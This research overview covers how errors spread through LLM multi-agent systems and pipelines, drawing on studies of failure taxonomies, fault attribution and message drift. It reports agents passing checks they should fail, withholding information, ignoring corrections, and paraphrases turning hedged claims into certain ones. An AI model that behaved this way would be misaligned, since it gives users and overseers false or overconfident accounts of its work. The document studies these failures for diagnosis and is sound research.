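# How one faulty component spreads errors through multi-agent systems and tool pipelines

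## What an error cascade is and how it is measured

An error cascade is the spread of one fault's effects through parts of a system that were working correctly. In software built on large language models, these parts are models, tools and stored files, and each depends on what another has produced. A wrong figure from one model can lead to a wrong calculation in the next and a wrong recommendation at the end, even though only the first model made a mistake. A later model can also detect the wrong figure and correct it. Whether the error spreads or is corrected depends on which components receive which outputs, what they do with them, and any checks in between.

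### A small team and its parts

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a borrower still meets the terms of its loan. The loan allows liabilities of up to five times equity (assets minus liabilities). The borrower's accounts show assets of 500 million and liabilities of 400 million, so equity is 100 million, the ratio is 4.0, and the borrower is within the limit.

Three agents do the work. A gatherer finds the two figures in the accounts, a calculator computes the ratio, and a writer drafts a short report with a verdict. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, such as a search or a call to a program, and reading the result before choosing the next. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define an agent by its model, its available actions, its memory, and the rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. A system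 with more than one agent is a *multi-agent system*. An agent that reviews its own work is still one agent, because it makes all its decisions in a single loop.

The bank could add an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides the request, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other three agents would then be its *subagents*. Or the bank could do without an orchestrator and fix the order in advance, from gatherer to calculator to writer, which would make the team a *pipeline*. Pipeline stages don't have to be agents. For example, the calculator could be a few lines of ordinary code.

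Agents pass information to each other in messages or through *shared state*, which is data that several agents read and write, such as a common memory or a spreadsheet. An error in a message goes to that message's recipients, while a wrong cell in a spreadsheet remains there for every agent that later opens the file.

### Who reads whose output

A system's *topology* is the pattern of which agents receive output from which others. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a directed graph, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output becomes part of the second's input.

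In a *chain*, each agent reads the output of the one before it, as in the loan pipeline. An error at the start has only one route, which passes through every later agent. In a *star*, an orchestrator at the hub sends instructions to subagents and collects their results. One subagent's error can reach another only through the hub, but an error at the hub can reach all the subagents at once. In a *mesh*, every agent reads every other agent's output, so four agents have twelve one-way links and ten agents have ninety. An error can spread by many routes, but each agent also has several sources to compare.

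*Independent* agents work separately and send their results to an aggregator, so they can't mislead or correct each other. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joins the answers together without comparing them, so it doesn't remove errors either. Kim and colleagues call the star "centralized" and the mesh "decentralized", and they add a hybrid, a star with some direct links between subagents.

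### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

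If the gatherer reads the wrong row of the balance sheet and notes liabilities of 440 million, the misreading is the fault and the 440 million in its notes is the error. Nothing has failed yet, and nothing will if the gatherer corrects the note before sending it on. Once it sends the wrong figure, the gatherer has failed, and its failure is an external fault for the calculator. The calculator subtracts 440 million from assets of 500 million, gets equity of 60 million, and divides 440 by 60 to get a ratio of 7.3. The writer then wrongly tells the bank that the loan terms were breached, which is a failure of the whole system.

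So the sequence from fault to error to failure repeats at each boundary between components, and it can stop at any of them. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach a system's output. They add that an outside fault can harm a receiver only where it has a vulnerability. The calculator is vulnerable because it never compares its equity figure with the one printed in the accounts, where it would have found 100 instead of 60.

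### A cascade, or several mistakes

In an error cascade, the later agents correctly process bad input, so fixing the first fault also fixes everything after it. A report with three wrong statements is not necessarily the result of a cascade. If the gatherer misreads the liabilities and the writer separately misquotes the loan limit, there are two faults, and each has to be fixed separately.

Components can also produce similar errors without a cascade. Three gatherers built on the same model may all misread the same badly laid-out table and give matching answers without exchanging any messages. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a shared cause *related* faults, and the similar failures that result *common-mode* failures.

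Real runs often combine a cascade with independent faults. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from where a fault entered to where the failure appeared. The median path had five recorded hops, which is consistent with a cascade, but in 34 of the runs a second, causally independent fault also contributed to the failure. A language model did the tracing, and the study has no measure of agreement between human readers and the model on the full set of labels. There is a partial check for the 88 runs in which a human had labelled a "decisive" step. The model's starting point fell within one step of that label in 59% of them.

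Fault injection gives stronger evidence of what caused an error than reading a log afterward does. The experimenter runs the same task with and without a planted fault, repeats both versions many times because model outputs vary, and attributes the average difference to the fault.

### The arithmetic of stages in series

Even without any special mechanism for spreading errors, long sequences are fragile. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the first stage is right, *p*₂ the chance that the second is right when the first was, and so on. The chance that all *n* stages are right is the product:

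*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If ten stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For twenty stages, the figure is about 36%.

If a check after each stage catches and repairs 80% of that stage's errors, the error rate per stage falls from 5% to 1%, and all ten stages are right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Avižienis and colleagues call the 80% *coverage*, the probability that a protective technique works given that an error has occurred. Even though each check misses a fifth of errors, using one after every stage cuts failures from about 40 in 100 to about 10.

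These results assume that errors at different stages are independent, that no later stage recovers from an earlier error, and that every stage is necessary to the outcome. The 80% check repairs an error before it leaves its stage, so it doesn't count as later recovery. Real systems break all three assumptions, but this doesn't always make them less reliable.

If failures are not independent, ten stages that each score 95% in testing can together succeed on anywhere from 50% to 95% of tasks. The sequence succeeds 95% of the time if all ten stages fail on the same difficult 5% of tasks, but only half the time if each stage fails on a different 5%.

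When components tend to fail on the same tasks, a chain fails less often, but redundancy gives less protection. Three independent gatherers with 95% accuracy will produce a wrong majority in fewer than 1% of tasks, but three that always fail together will do so in 5%. Correlated errors could also push coverage below the 80% figure, since a checker built on the same model as the worker may miss the errors the worker makes.

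Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the effects of shared and local errors. They planted factual errors in question-answering tasks and ran the tasks through six team designs on three Qwen models. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The teams were weak even without the errors, at least on the oldest model (one mesh fell from 38% correct to 8%), so the exact sizes may not carry over to better teams. Still, the gap suggests that a team can tolerate one misinformed member much better than a common source of misinformation.

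The second assumption is that no later step changes the value. Such a change helps when the writer sees a ratio of 7.3, finds it odd beside last year's report, and rechecks the accounts. It hurts when the writer "corrects" a true but surprising 4.0. Wang and colleagues found that evidence of an error was not enough for agents to recover from it. In 68 of their 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but never fully removed the wrong information. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. However, the sample contains only failed runs. A run with full recovery would probably have succeeded and been left out, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often recovery works in general.

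The third assumption can fail because many stages don't affect the outcome. If the gatherer looks up the wrong number of employees for a background paragraph, the verdict on the loan stays the same. A system can also depend on components that nobody counted as stages. Wang and colleagues found an example by accident in 58 failed runs of a team of agents called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those, the harness (the ordinary program that runs the agents) then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Multiplying the agents' accuracies together would have left out both the filter and the harness.

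### Three measures of spread

The simplest way to measure a cascade is to count the components that adopt the error. Xie and colleagues define *s*ᵢ(*t*) as the probability that agent *i* has adopted a given false claim at round *t*, and average it over the *n* agents:

*S*(*t*) = (*s*₁(*t*) + … + *s*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

An agent has adopted a claim if its output asserts the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. A text search for "440" would wrongly count a writer that notes "one row gives 440 million, but the total is 400 million", which repeats the false figure without adopting it. The search would also miss a writer that declares a breach because of the false figure but never mentions it.

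A second measure is the change in the error's size from the first component to the last. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents answer a question in sequence, each given the earlier answers. They broke every answer into single factual claims, scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), and averaged the scores. The amplification factor is the last agent's average score divided by the first agent's. The error has grown (*amplification*) if the factor is above 1 and shrunk (*damping*) if it is below 1. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.644.

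Factual accuracy over the same chains also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so that result is not clearly good news for chains. Averaging over claims has another weakness, because an agent that adds nine true statements will lower the score even if it leaves the original false one unchanged.

The third measure is the fall in final task success, which is the success rate without the fault minus the rate with it. Yu and colleagues report losses of this kind. This measure is the closest to what users care about, but it shows the least about what happened during the run. A final answer can be correct because no agent adopted the error, or because the last agent corrected an error that all the others had adopted. Yu and colleagues therefore also compare the paired runs message by message. They score separately whether a changed message got worse, because a message can also change when an agent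 corrects something.

The three can differ widely, as the loan team's runs show. In one run, the gatherer reads liabilities as 404 million, which gives a ratio of 4.21. In another, it reads 440 million, which gives 7.33, but the writer finds an older filing with a ratio of 3.67 and reports the average, 5.5. In the last run, everything is correct until the writer types the ratio as 40 instead of 4.0 and declares a breach. The table measures size as the error in the ratio implied by an agent's output.

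| Run | Agents relying on a false figure | Error in the ratio, first agent to last | Verdict on the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities read as 404 | 3 of 3 | 0.21 to 0.21 (factor 1) | Right |
| Liabilities read as 440, then averaged | 3 of 3 | 3.33 to 1.50 (factor 0.45) | Wrong |
| Writer's typing slip | 1 of 3 | 0 to 36 (no factor) | Wrong |

Full adoption does no harm in the first run. The second run fails even though the error shrank by more than half, and the last run fails without a cascade.

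Whether the error grows or shrinks also depends on the unit. If size means the percentage error in the figure each agent passes on, then in the second run the gatherer's 440 is 10% too high and the writer's 5.5 is 37.5% too high, so the error counts as amplified instead of damped.

Published results are ambiguous in the same way. Kim and colleagues give two amplification factors for the same set of team designs. One divides a team's error rate by that of a single agent and ranges from roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The other is an estimate from the text in the execution logs and ranges from about 4 to 17. This second factor reflects the extra work that coordination failures cause, so a value of 17 does not mean that a team gives 17 times as many wrong answers.

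## Classifying failures in 1,642 recorded runs

Fault injection shows how a system responds to a planted error. To learn which errors arise on their own, researchers read *traces*, the recorded messages, tool calls and results of ordinary runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and sorted what went wrong into 14 failure modes, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Several later studies use MAST's labels or compare their own with them.

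### Collecting and labelling the runs

The traces come from seven open-source frameworks. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs specialists for services such as email and music. Magentic-One and OpenManus handle general tasks. AG2 is a toolkit for building agent teams, and the researchers used it mostly for mathematics. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but the tasks differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

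AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 runs, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied only 30 each. The published list of runs adds up to 1,542. The missing 100 are evidently MetaGPT runs using CodeLlama, which appear in a later table. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

To find the failure modes, six annotators read 150 traces from five of the frameworks without predefined categories, continuing until they found no new kinds of failure. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on them.

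Three annotators then completed three rounds of labelling. In each round, they independently labelled five new traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the annotators had just spent about ten hours settling what the labels meant. On two frameworks that had not been used to develop the definitions, agreement was 0.79.

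OpenAI's language model o1 labelled the full collection. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, but that figure is misleadingly high because most failure modes are absent from most runs, and every correct "no" counts as a match. The model found 77% of the failures that humans had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked were also in the human labels.

A different judge can give quite different labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, ran the original judging prompt on 851 of the traces with two newer models. They compared the results with the published labels using macro-F1, which combines missed and false labels into a score from 0 to 1 and weights all 14 modes equally. The stronger model scored 0.363 and the cheaper one 0.131. Rare modes pull this average down, and o1 had assigned most of the published labels, so the low scores don't prove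 the newer models wrong. But they do make small differences in how often each mode occurs hard to trust.

### The fourteen modes

Cemri and colleagues divide the modes into system design issues (the first five in the table), misalignment between agents (the next six) and task verification (the last three). The right-hand column, which is not part of MAST, sorts the modes by where they usually occur in an error cascade.

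| Failure mode | Share of labels | Place in a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | Starts a fault |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Starts a fault |
| Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Starts a fault |
| Loses conversation history | 2.8% | Starts a fault |
| Doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% | Starts a fault |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Starts a fault |
| Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Passes it on |
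| Drifts from the task | 7.4% | Starts a fault |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | Passes it on |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Passes it on |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Starts a fault |
| Ends too early | 6.2% | Starts a fault |
| Verifies incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | Fails to stop it |
| Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% | Fails to stop it |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. Repeated steps account for about one label in six, but that doesn't mean one run in six contained them. The three groups now total 44.2%, 32.4% and 23.5%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, still gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, from an earlier version of MAST with a little over 200 traces.

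One run described by Liu and colleagues shows the whole sequence. The agents had to build a command-line file-transfer program. A reviewer noticed that the program needed support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester could see this feedback but wrote tests for an unrelated square function, and the next review accepted them. The defect started in the code, survived because one agent ignored another's input, and reached the end because a check passed when it should have failed.

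The failure modes that pass a fault on make up less than a tenth of the labels, but this doesn't mean cascades are rare, because MAST labels only agents' mistakes. The loan team's calculator, which did correct arithmetic on a wrong figure, would probably get no label.

### Why counting modes doesn't give the cause

In one AppWorld run, an agent in charge of a phone service knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and its logins failed repeatedly until the task failed. In a count of failures, the withheld format and the missing question are two equal entries, and the repeated logins could easily be a third. But if the first agent had mentioned the format, the other failures probably wouldn't have happened. A failure mode can therefore be common because other failures often cause it.

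Successful runs contain failure modes too. Cemri and colleagues compared successes and failures in ChatDev and MetaGPT and concluded that some modes, such as not recognizing when to stop and withholding information, are especially "fatal" because they appeared almost only in failed runs. But the percentages fit samples of about 30 runs per framework, which is too few to separate harmful modes from harmless ones. At that size, the first of these modes would have occurred in four failed runs and the second in two. In MetaGPT, disobeying the task specification was more common among successes (33.3%) than failures (16.7%).

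Repairing a system and running it again is a better test. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended discussions with the chief executive before covering every requirement. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the reviewers to look for edge cases. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A second repair let work return for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviews had been addressed, and success reached 40.6%.

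These are gains of three and five tasks, and either could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the better repair raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

The AG2 experiments were larger, with 200 mathematics problems and six repetitions. A clearer prompt with a verification step raised accuracy from about 84% to 89% or 90% on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier helped by a similar amount on GPT-4o, but on GPT-4 the gain was under one percentage point and not statistically significant. The repairs also reduced several failure modes at once, so even here it isn't clear which mode had lowered accuracy the most.

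### Finding the step that mattered

Other research tries to find the origin of each failure directly. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether a method can identify the responsible agent and step from the trace of a failed run. That step is the *decisive error*, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

The decisive error isn't always the first mistake. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves incomplete information. A later agent can notice the gap and fill it. But if an agent invents the missing content, later agents have little reason to doubt it, and the invention is the decisive error.

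Early results were poor. On traces of about ten steps, the leading methods identified the right step around 15% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On traces of close to a hundred steps, accuracy fell almost to zero.

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose DCFA, which uses a language model to list everything in the trace that looks wrong and build a graph of which steps depended on which. The model links two steps only if it judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses the graph to pick a likely cause of the failure, then examines the surrounding steps by judging whether the outcome would change if the early part of the run were corrected. In tests with six models, DCFA improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over the previous best methods.

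The imagined corrections are a weakness because the model predicts how the rest of the run would have gone, and nobody reruns the system to check. DCFA also uses the correct answer to the task, which is available on a benchmark but usually not when a real system fails.

AgenTracer uses a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to find faulty steps. According to Liu and colleagues, the training traces came from injecting faults and from replaying runs with changes, so the developers had evidence of where each failure began. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AEGIS, which also generates training data by injecting faults and bases them on categories of failure. However, injected faults may not resemble those that arise naturally.

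Liu and colleagues' own method, MAScope, infers a team's topology, such as a chain or a star, from its messages. It then gives a language-model judge that topology, a description of its typical problems and how often each MAST failure mode has occurred in it. MAScope outputs a set of MAST labels, which identify the type of failure but not the agent or step responsible.

Topology information raised the cheaper judge's macro-F1 on the 851 traces from 0.173 to 0.350, and the stronger judge's from 0.372 to 0.399. But each framework in those traces had only one topology. ChatDev was always a chain and Magentic-One always a star, so giving a judge the topology also gave it, in effect, the framework and how often each label occurs there. On a second set of traces, with injected faults and other frameworks, the cheaper judge improved only from 0.304 to 0.321. Topology may well help with diagnosis,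 but most of the large gain on the first set could come from identifying the framework.

Some failures also have no single origin. For example, Wang, Wen and colleagues found runs with a second, independent fault. In such cases, DCFA's definition selects the error whose correction would help most, but fixing only that error would still leave the task unfinished.

### A taxonomy built from debates

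*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) classifies failures in a different kind of teamwork, debate, in which agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The questions cover medicine, finance, ethics, coding and facts that take several steps to look up. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of those that went beyond one round.

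This taxonomy has six categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. MAST has no category for recovery, so a team that receives a correction and then drifts back to its old answer would be classified there as ignored input or bad verification, if at all. Language models did most of the labelling in this study too. On a sample of 200 runs, their category labels agreed closely with human ones (an F1 of 0.91).

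Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the runs and consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. The recovery figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer after several rounds has failed to recover almost by definition. The runs were also all failures, so they can't show whether the same behaviour is just as common in successful runs.

Pitre and colleagues therefore labelled 500 successful debates for comparison, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Recovery failures occurred in 37% of successes and 94% of failures, and a wrong framing of the question persisted through the debate in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. The judge labelled the successes without access to the outcome, but the labels for the failures seem to come from the original process,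 which had access to it. This could inflate the gap, though a general bias toward finding fault in failed runs should also have raised their rate of reasoning errors.

The groups' answers support the same conclusion without relying on a judge's labels. These debates corrected more errors than they created, but when the majority started out wrong, the group reached the right answer only about a third of the time. Groups with a correct initial majority ended up wrong about 9% of the time. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but giving agents access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of factual questions.

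Pitre and colleagues note that their debates do not cover software teams, shared workspaces or agents that interact through files or memory. MAST is more useful for those cases, although its traces come from teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failure modes for agents that act for different people and keep private data, and some of these modes have no counterpart in MAST.

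### Whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't remove all of these failures, because many come from how the team of agents is organized. Their main evidence is that repairs helped while the model stayed the same. This shows that design matters, but a better model might have fixed the same problems without any repair.

Their data include a more direct test. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on a weak model (CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters) and a much stronger one (Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion). The average number of failure modes per run fell from 6.9 with the weak model to 2.5 with the stronger one. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 in which selected modes appeared.

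| Failure mode | ChatDev, weak model | ChatDev, strong model | MetaGPT, weak model | MetaGPT, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Drifts from the task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Repeats finished steps | 97 | 96 | 99 | 35 |
| Doesn't recognize when to stop | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Ends too early | 25 | 1 | 26 | 47 |
| Verifies incompletely or not at all | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |

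The stronger model almost eliminated lost history and drift in both frameworks. It also nearly eliminated failures to recognize when to stop in MetaGPT, but it made no real difference to those failures or to repetition in ChatDev. MetaGPT's verification failures persisted, and it ended runs too early more often than with the weaker model. Since different problems survived in each framework on the same model, the framework probably contributed to them. This is good support for the conjecture, but both models are now old.

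Newer models have so far had a more limited test. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), who include several of MAST's creators, applied the labels to 310 attempts to diagnose faults in computer infrastructure. Failed runs had an average of 5.3 failure modes with GPT-OSS-120B, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 2.6 with Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful of the three. Gemini never lost its conversation history, but incorrect verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Each run had only one agent, so the study can't show how better models affect communication between agents.

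Studying the same kind of task, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* that agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans more than half the time, about as often as those on the weaker o4-mini. They then moved the planning and record-keeping into ordinary code and left the model to judge one component at a time. The average score rose sevenfold on a measure that rewards getting the diagnosis right in most repeated runs.

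Artificial Analysis tested later models on a version of these tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. Stronger models still fail, but the score has no failure labels, so we can't tell from it whether the remaining failures are the ones in MAST. To find out, researchers would need to run the original frameworks and tasks on current models and have the same judge label the runs.

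## A correct message passed down a chain of models

A chain of models can turn a correct message into a wrong one even if no single model makes a large mistake. In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next, and the last version often differs wildly from the first, although nobody meant to change it. Models that summarize, translate or rephrase each other's output can distort a message in the same way, because the retelling itself introduces errors and every stage can add more.

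### Drift toward preferred forms

Psychologists have run the telephone game as an experiment since Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) repeated it with language models. They gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 generations. They used 20 starting texts and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at each step.

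They wanted to know whether the texts converge. An *attractor* is a value that texts tend to approach from many different starting points. To find one, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final = *a* + *b* × initial

If the slope *b* is close to 0, the starting text has little effect on the final one and the attractor is strong. The attractor lies where the initial and final values are equal, at *a* / (1 − *b*). If the final length is 300 characters plus a quarter of the initial length, the attractor is 400 characters, so a text of 1,200 characters shrinks to 600 and one of 200 grows to 350.

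Attractors were stronger when instructions were more open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts at the end of a chain often differed significantly from those after one step, so testing a single rewrite can miss what the chain eventually produces. A small bias in one direction adds up over many stages, while random changes partly cancel out.

### A hundred translations and back

None of those four properties shows whether a text is still true. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly. A model translated an English passage of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times in a row. The study used 150 passages each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The main models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), were small.

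One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. When the story was repeatedly translated between English and Thai, the second version was still close, though the car was now worth "up to" £50,000. By the tenth, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock, and there had been an explosion. The number 50,000 was there throughout, so a search for it would not have revealed that it had changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout.

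Mohamed and colleagues measured factuality with FActScore, which splits a retelling into single claims and reports the share that a reference text supports. They used the original passage as the reference and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. This method catches the explosion, but a retelling loses no points for leaving out a fact. The study's word-overlap measures are more sensitive to omissions.

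Factuality fell slowly when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and fastest when it was Thai. On news, it fell roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French for both models. The published rates are useful only for comparison, since 100 losses at Mistral's rate for Thai (0.038) would add up to 3.8 on a scale that ends at 1. Vietnamese did worse than the three European languages even though it also uses Latin letters, so the alphabet can't be the whole explanation. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less of some languages in training.

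They also conclude that more complex chains can distort more, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one test, each loop went through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral picked at random for each translation. After ten loops, the original supported only 6.3% of the claims. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5.4%, but those loops contained five translations instead of three, so the texts were retold 50 times instead of 30. Adding a third model, Gemma, raised the figure to 7.5%. With a single language, mixing Llama and Mistral gave a result between the two models for Thai and about the same as Mistral alone for French. The number of retellings and the quality of the weaker model could explain most of this. In a smaller test with rephrasing, however, the mix of all three models declined fastest.

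Larger models also lose information over repeated operations. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), 19 models edited a document and then undid the edit, for example by splitting a ledger into separate files and merging them again. After ten such round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Editing requires more restructuring than retelling, so the rate may not carry over to retold messages. The study also gives another reason to distrust short tests, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip (91.5 and 91.1 out of 100) but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten.

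### Instructions as a brake

Mohamed and colleagues tried two ways to slow the loss, using Llama on 30 news articles. The first was to lower the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of 1, factuality kept falling. Near zero, it dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then levelled off, though the errors from those two trips remained. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness gives the same output for the same input, so once a text comes through a round trip unchanged, every later trip repeats it.

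The second was a stricter prompt. The loosest version only asked for a translation, the standard one also asked the model to preserve all the original meaning, and the strictest told it not to add, omit or modify any details. More of the original survived with each stricter version.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines simulations that use language models as stand-ins for human societies, and reruns five of them. In one, a rumour chain from 2025, 15 agents had passed messages along accurately, but the prompt had told them to transmit the information "as accurately as possible". Without that instruction, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster (a coefficient of 0.011, p < 0.0001). *The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the accuracy came from the prompt and was not a natural tendency of the agents.

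The paper also says that the reported accuracy "vanished", because chains without the instruction did not differ significantly from chains whose agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). But the estimated difference was 0.044, four times the size of the significant effect, though much less precise. The experiment therefore shows that the instruction helped, but not that agents without it do as badly as agents told to be inaccurate.

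An instruction to be accurate spoils a simulation of human gossip, but in a pipeline it is an easy way to reduce the error that each stage adds. It does not give later stages a way to remove existing errors, because it holds each agent only to the text that agent received. If the second agent has turned a lorry into a bus, a third agent that follows the instruction perfectly will still report a bus.

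### From "probably" to a plain statement

A paraphrase can keep every fact in a message and still mislead by dropping the uncertainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that mentioned a chronic lung disease as one possible reason for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A model's paraphrase stated that the disease was the reason.

Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A separate model judged which version expressed more certainty, without knowing which was the original. Depending on the model and task, rewriting changed the certainty of 37.5% to 75% of the scientific sentences and 12.5% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it.

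The exact percentages depend on a judgement about which 129 human annotators often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the judging model matched their average view better than a typical annotator did. The overall shift toward certainty is more convincing than the percentages, since random disagreement should produce about as many decreases in certainty as increases.

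When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences five times in a row, the share whose certainty had been raised grew from 20% after the first paraphrase to 40% after the fifth, while the share whose certainty had been lowered stayed flat. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, changed the certainty of fewer findings than Haiku when rewriting them as news (56% compared with 75%), but the two models were nearly equal on radiology paraphrases (27% and 29%).

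Removing randomness increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly toward greater certainty. This can be consistent with the translation result because the two experiments measured different errors. Low temperature suppresses random errors, but it also makes a model choose its most likely wording every time. If that wording is the confident one, the hedge is always lost. A pipeline could therefore preserve facts better at low temperature but lose more caveats.

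Models drop a claim's conditions as well as its hedges. For example, a summary might turn a result about older patients with one form of a disease into a result about patients in general. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

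The style of a hedge may also affect whether it survives. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese video transcripts tended to drop conversational hedges, the equivalents of "I guess" or "maybe", more often than formal ones. Missing sources are harder to count. Belem and colleagues treat phrases such as "according to" as signs of certainty, but their overall rates don't separate lost sources from lost hedges such as "may".

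A system could try to recover the doubt by measuring how unsure the last model is. Emde and colleagues tested this in *Lost in Communication*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, using an orchestrator that relayed a subagent's reply. They applied four standard uncertainty measures to both agents, using three open-weight models. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed, which Emde and colleagues call *vanishing uncertainty*. A likely reason is that an orchestrator copying "40 million" can be almost certain which words come next, however unsure the subagent was about the amount.

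*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how a message's format can hide doubt in the same way. An agent that can barely decide between two companies with similar names sends the same search request as an agent that is sure. The next agent receives a well-formed request or a neat table entry and may mistake its tidiness for reliability.

### Four retellings of one note

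Suppose the bank from the loan example receives this note:

> A former employee says the borrower probably owes its suppliers another 40 million that is missing from the accounts, if the disputed March invoices are valid. We haven't seen the invoices.

Four agents summarize it in turn, each reading only the previous version.

| Retelling | What it lost | Could a later reader notice? |
|---|---|---|
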